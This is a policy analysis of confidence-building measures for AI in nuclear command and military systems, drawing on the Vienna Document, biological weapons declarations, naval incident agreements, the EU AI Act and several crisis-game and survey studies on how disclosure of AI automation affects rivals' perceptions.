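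Rules on distance and signals would be easy to apply to drone boats, which can keep 500 metres away as well as a destroyer can. But their operators would have less incentive to obey, because they risk only the boat, while a captain who risks a collision with another warship endangers his own crew. The approach also depends on each side seeing what the other does, such as turning a gun towards a ship's bridge. No one outside a command bunker can see an officer accept a computer's assessment without checking it.

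### The Vienna Document and Miotto's proposal

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, sets out the most detailed exchange of military information that rivals have practised. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) send each other yearly data on their troops, major weapons and defence plans. They give 42 days' notice of exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops, and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. A neighbour worried by unusual military activity can also demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

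For years, the Vienna Document's rules for notifying and observing military exercises worked routinely. Its predecessor, the Stockholm Document, had already produced a small breakthrough in August 1987, when American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. But troop thresholds encourage evasion. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the number that would have required observers, and Western governments believed the true total was several times higher.

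The worst failure came in February 2022, when Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask Russia about the forces gathering on Ukraine's border. Russia did not explain, skipped the follow-up meetings, and invaded on 24 February. It later stopped sending its yearly data. The refusal was itself a warning, but public satellite photographs had already shown the troops. If Russia had been preparing new targeting software instead, its neighbours might have had no evidence beyond the refusal.

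Miotto accepts that states will not amend the document soon, and proposes that they use it as a model for voluntary measures. The proposal concentrates on equipment because software is hard to inspect. Miotto argues that if a state puts an AI-guided surveillance drone on its border, its neighbours will care less about whether the software works than about why the drone is there.

The first two columns of the table summarise the proposal. The third adds an assessment, not found in the proposal, of what each measure would offer a nuclear-armed rival.

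| Vienna Document provision | Version for military AI | Value to a nuclear-armed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Information on defence plans, budgets and doctrine | Add spending, research and doctrine on AI | Shows priorities, but probably not which warning systems use AI |
| Seminars on doctrine for senior officers | Discuss how AI is changing doctrine and the structure of forces | Could expose different meanings of terms such as "human control" |
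| Contact points for hazardous incidents | Explain, for example, why an AI-guided drone crossed a border | High, if the owner calls quickly |
| Secure network for exchanging data | Share the place, equipment and nature of AI incidents | Builds up a record of ordinary failures, which makes the next one less alarming |
| Demonstrations of new major weapons | Show what an AI-equipped vehicle does, without revealing its code | Little, because the most worrying systems are not vehicles |

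Miotto's argument about the border drone is persuasive for tanks and aircraft, but it fails for early warning, where the rival already knows what the system is for and wants to know whether it works. Miotto leaves out warships and nuclear command systems because the Vienna Document does not cover them. Only four of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the OSCE: the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

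Miotto argues that rivals can agree on software, citing the 16 voluntary measures on cyberspace that OSCE members adopted between 2013 and 2016, which include exchanges of doctrine. The measures show that agreement is possible, but they are poor evidence that it changes behaviour. Russia was among the states that adopted them, and hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016.

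### Declarations on biology

Biology resembles AI more closely than tanks or ships do. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a visitor may not be able to tell which. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1986 its members agreed to make yearly declarations, which they expanded in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

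Many members do not send declarations. In 2018 only about 80 of some 180 did, and the share did not reach half until about 2021. Filling in the forms takes work, some governments have little to report, and members that send nothing face no consequences. Many of the declarations are also closed to the public.

Taking part also proved little about a state's honesty. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet after signing it built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. From 1987 the Soviet Union submitted yearly declarations that did not expose the continuing programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, exposed it after he defected to Britain in 1989.

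In its 1992 declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme that had begun in 1946. The declaration form had a section for such disclosures, but Russia made the admission after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Boris Yeltsin wanted Western help.

A yearly declaration on nuclear AI could borrow the standard form, which makes answers comparable and omissions easy to spot. It would probably have the same weaknesses too. It might even do worse, because a weapons laboratory has a building, staff who can defect, and germs that can leak, while engineers can copy a model onto another computer and leave no trace outside.

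### What the measures caused

Better relations might explain much of the apparent success of these measures. Governments tend to agree on CBMs when they already want calm. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis, in the same summer as a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range missiles at the same summit where their navies signed the rules for ships. The Vienna Document came as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was falling apart. In each case, goodwill could have produced both the agreement and the calm that followed.

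One way to separate the two is to look at what happened when relations got worse.

The Incidents at Sea agreement does best on this test. The early 1980s were among the tensest years of the Cold War, yet incidents stayed well below their old level and the officers kept meeting. This is not conclusive evidence that the agreement worked, because by then the Soviet navy had a large ocean-going fleet and so had more to lose from collisions.

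Experience with China also suggests that rules alone are not enough. The United States and China agreed on similar rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air a year later. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the previous decade. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely and avoid damage. China objects to American patrols near its coast, so making those patrols safer is not its main aim.

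The hotline's effect is easier to see in single messages. Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, sent before détente began, answered a specific doubt that Soviet officers could have had within the hour, although nobody can show that they would have misread the aircraft without it. The Vienna Document fails the test because Russia stopped cooperating when its neighbours most needed the information. In the biological declarations, candour clearly followed political change.

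The evidence therefore best supports narrow rules about conduct that both sides can see and that protect the people who follow them. Rules requiring notice of drones near submarine bases would cover visible conduct but only partly protect the people who follow them. Rules for checking early-warning software would protect the people who follow them, but the other side could not see the checks.

### Romansky's lessons from the European Union

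Romansky puts more weight on measures concerning behaviour, such as dialogue and hotlines, than on measures concerning capabilities, because outsiders cannot easily inspect software. She also holds that information exchanges can achieve their aims without verification. The biological declarations give reason to doubt this when one side is determined to cheat.

Romansky's model is the EU's AI Act of 2024, a law on civilian AI. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. She draws four lessons for talks on military AI: they should turn principles into specific requirements, concentrate on risks, involve companies and researchers, and create a body to oversee the results. By her count, at least eight international initiatives already deal with military AI, and they have spent much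 of their time on definitions.

Sorting uses of AI by risk would transfer well to nuclear-armed states. They could rule out automated launch, agree on testing and human checks for AI in early warning, and let each army decide how to use AI in truck maintenance. They might then argue less about how to define AI.

Romansky also treats the negotiation of the act as a confidence-building measure, because it brought governments, firms and experts together for years. This is the weakest part of the analogy. EU members are not military adversaries and have a common court to enforce their laws, yet they still kept military AI out of the act. France is the only nuclear-armed state among them. Agreement between allies under a binding law is little evidence of whether China would believe an American statement.

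### The Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 study

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) studied AI in nuclear command directly in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with State Department funding. After roundtables and two workshops, they ran a table-top exercise whose participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, and leading AI researchers, many of them safety specialists. The study does not give the number of participants and mentions no Russian or Chinese officials. Wehsener and colleagues regret that both governments had largely avoided such discussions.

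The players advised the leader of one of four fictional countries through a growing crisis. They first decided whether to put AI into nuclear command, then whether to match a rival that had done so. In later rounds, the AI merged data, recommended decisions, came under attack and finally helped choose targets.

Players trusted human advisers more than software, though Wehsener and colleagues did not measure by how much. Players also worried that a rival in a hurry would skip testing its systems. Many kept their own systems on during the crisis to see how well they performed, but did not want to act on their output. Some accepted a program that estimated how to reduce casualties but balked at one that estimated the risk of escalation.

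Some players wanted to tell the adversary that their systems were still experimental. That might have calmed a rival, but a state could make the same claim to hide a finished system. Officials and engineers also meant different things by "explainable". Engineers meant a technical property of the model, while officials usually meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. If people from the same country can misunderstand the word when they are in the same room, a Chinese reader could easily misunderstand an American promise of explainable AI.

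The participants proposed CBMs in four groups, and the appendix sets out 12 measures.

| Group | Measures | Example with least effort | Example with most effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | 2 | A general says that the United States would not build an AI "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign a joint agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | 4 | An official promises a human in the loop for launch systems | States agree on testing standards, with inspections |
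| Crisis communication | 3 | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI weapon | The American president calls the Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline |
| Education and openness | 3 | An official explains in public how AI might affect strategic stability | States exchange common definitions of AI uses and threats |

The appendix places versions of each measure on a scale from less to more effort and international collaboration. The steps in between are much the same for most measures: a national declaration, a bilateral agreement, a UN working group. The scale does not rate how well the measures would work, and the appendix contains no scores, votes or ranking. The exercise also never compared a crisis in which the countries had adopted a measure with one in which they had not, so it produced ideas but did not test them.

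The Institute for Security and Technology ran a larger exercise in April 2025. Its report, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), says that more than 60 officials, engineers and others worked through four imagined futures, with names such as "AI Arms Race" and "Human Controlled Stability". According to the exercise booklet, *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), the designers included the state of international agreements as one of the uncertainties and urged players not to "fight the scenario". An exercise that starts from a stable world with good agreements cannot show that the agreements caused the stability.

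### Experiments on what players and voters know

There is very little direct evidence on whether a government's voluntary statement about AI in its nuclear forces makes a rival's officials less fearful or more careful. No published experiment appears to have tested this, though a few studies address related questions.

The closest example is in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes two crisis games from early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was threatened and then attacked by a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers scripted the rival's moves and assigned the players at random to two groups. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its security institutions. The other knew that the rival had such AI, but not how much or where.

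The groups did not differ significantly on most measures. They used a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools, chose similar targets and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. Knowledge seemed to affect how they sent signals in the first round, when each player chose three responses. The informed group chose the mildest kind of response ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group. Mid-level responses made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the informed group's, apparently because the uninformed group wanted to probe what the rival could do. After the rival's large conventional attack in the last round, the uninformed group retaliated significantly harder, though without nuclear weapons.

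The last result is just what supporters of transparency would predict. It is also fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was clearly significant. If each had the usual 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among six would be:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group. The informed group learned that the two sides' AI was roughly balanced, and that balance may have reassured it more than simply having information about the rival's AI. The information also came from the group's own intelligence service, and a rival's press release might have had no effect.

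A larger study of cyber weapons suggests the opposite. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran crisis games with 580 players and varied whether teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, or a weakness in their own. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that were confident they could hack the enemy were the greater danger, because they attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively.

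The two studies may be compatible, because officials could become more patient when they learn what a rival's software does and bolder when they learn how to break it. If so, that is another reason to disclose who checks a warning system but not which signals it misses. However, this interpretation relies on two quite different games, one of which did not involve AI.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) show that news about nuclear automation can change what people believe. They surveyed 117 members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, of about 800 and 1,060 people. They asked respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was warning NATO not to intervene. In one version, President Putin threatened a nuclear strike and kept the decision for himself. In another, he announced that a computer would launch automatically.

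In the first survey, automation raised the public's average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 11% to 20%. In the second survey, which used milder wording, the effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant. Members of Parliament, unlike the public, did not expect more accidents from the automated system.

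These surveys tested reactions to a threat, not to reassurance. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, so they had no reason to suspect a bluff. The results therefore do not show that a promise of human control would lower fear by as much as automation raised it. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, they do suggest a perverse incentive, because a government that wants to frighten its opponents could gain from announcing that it has given up control.

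A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Organisers could give several hundred officers the same ambiguous crisis and vary only what the rival had said about its warning software: nothing, an unsupported promise, or a promise backed by a demonstration that neutral experts had watched. They could then compare the officers' estimates of the chance of an accidental launch and the advice the officers gave their leaders. Recruiting Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani officers would be harder, but their reactions matter as much as those of the Americans and Britons who have supplied most of the evidence so far.
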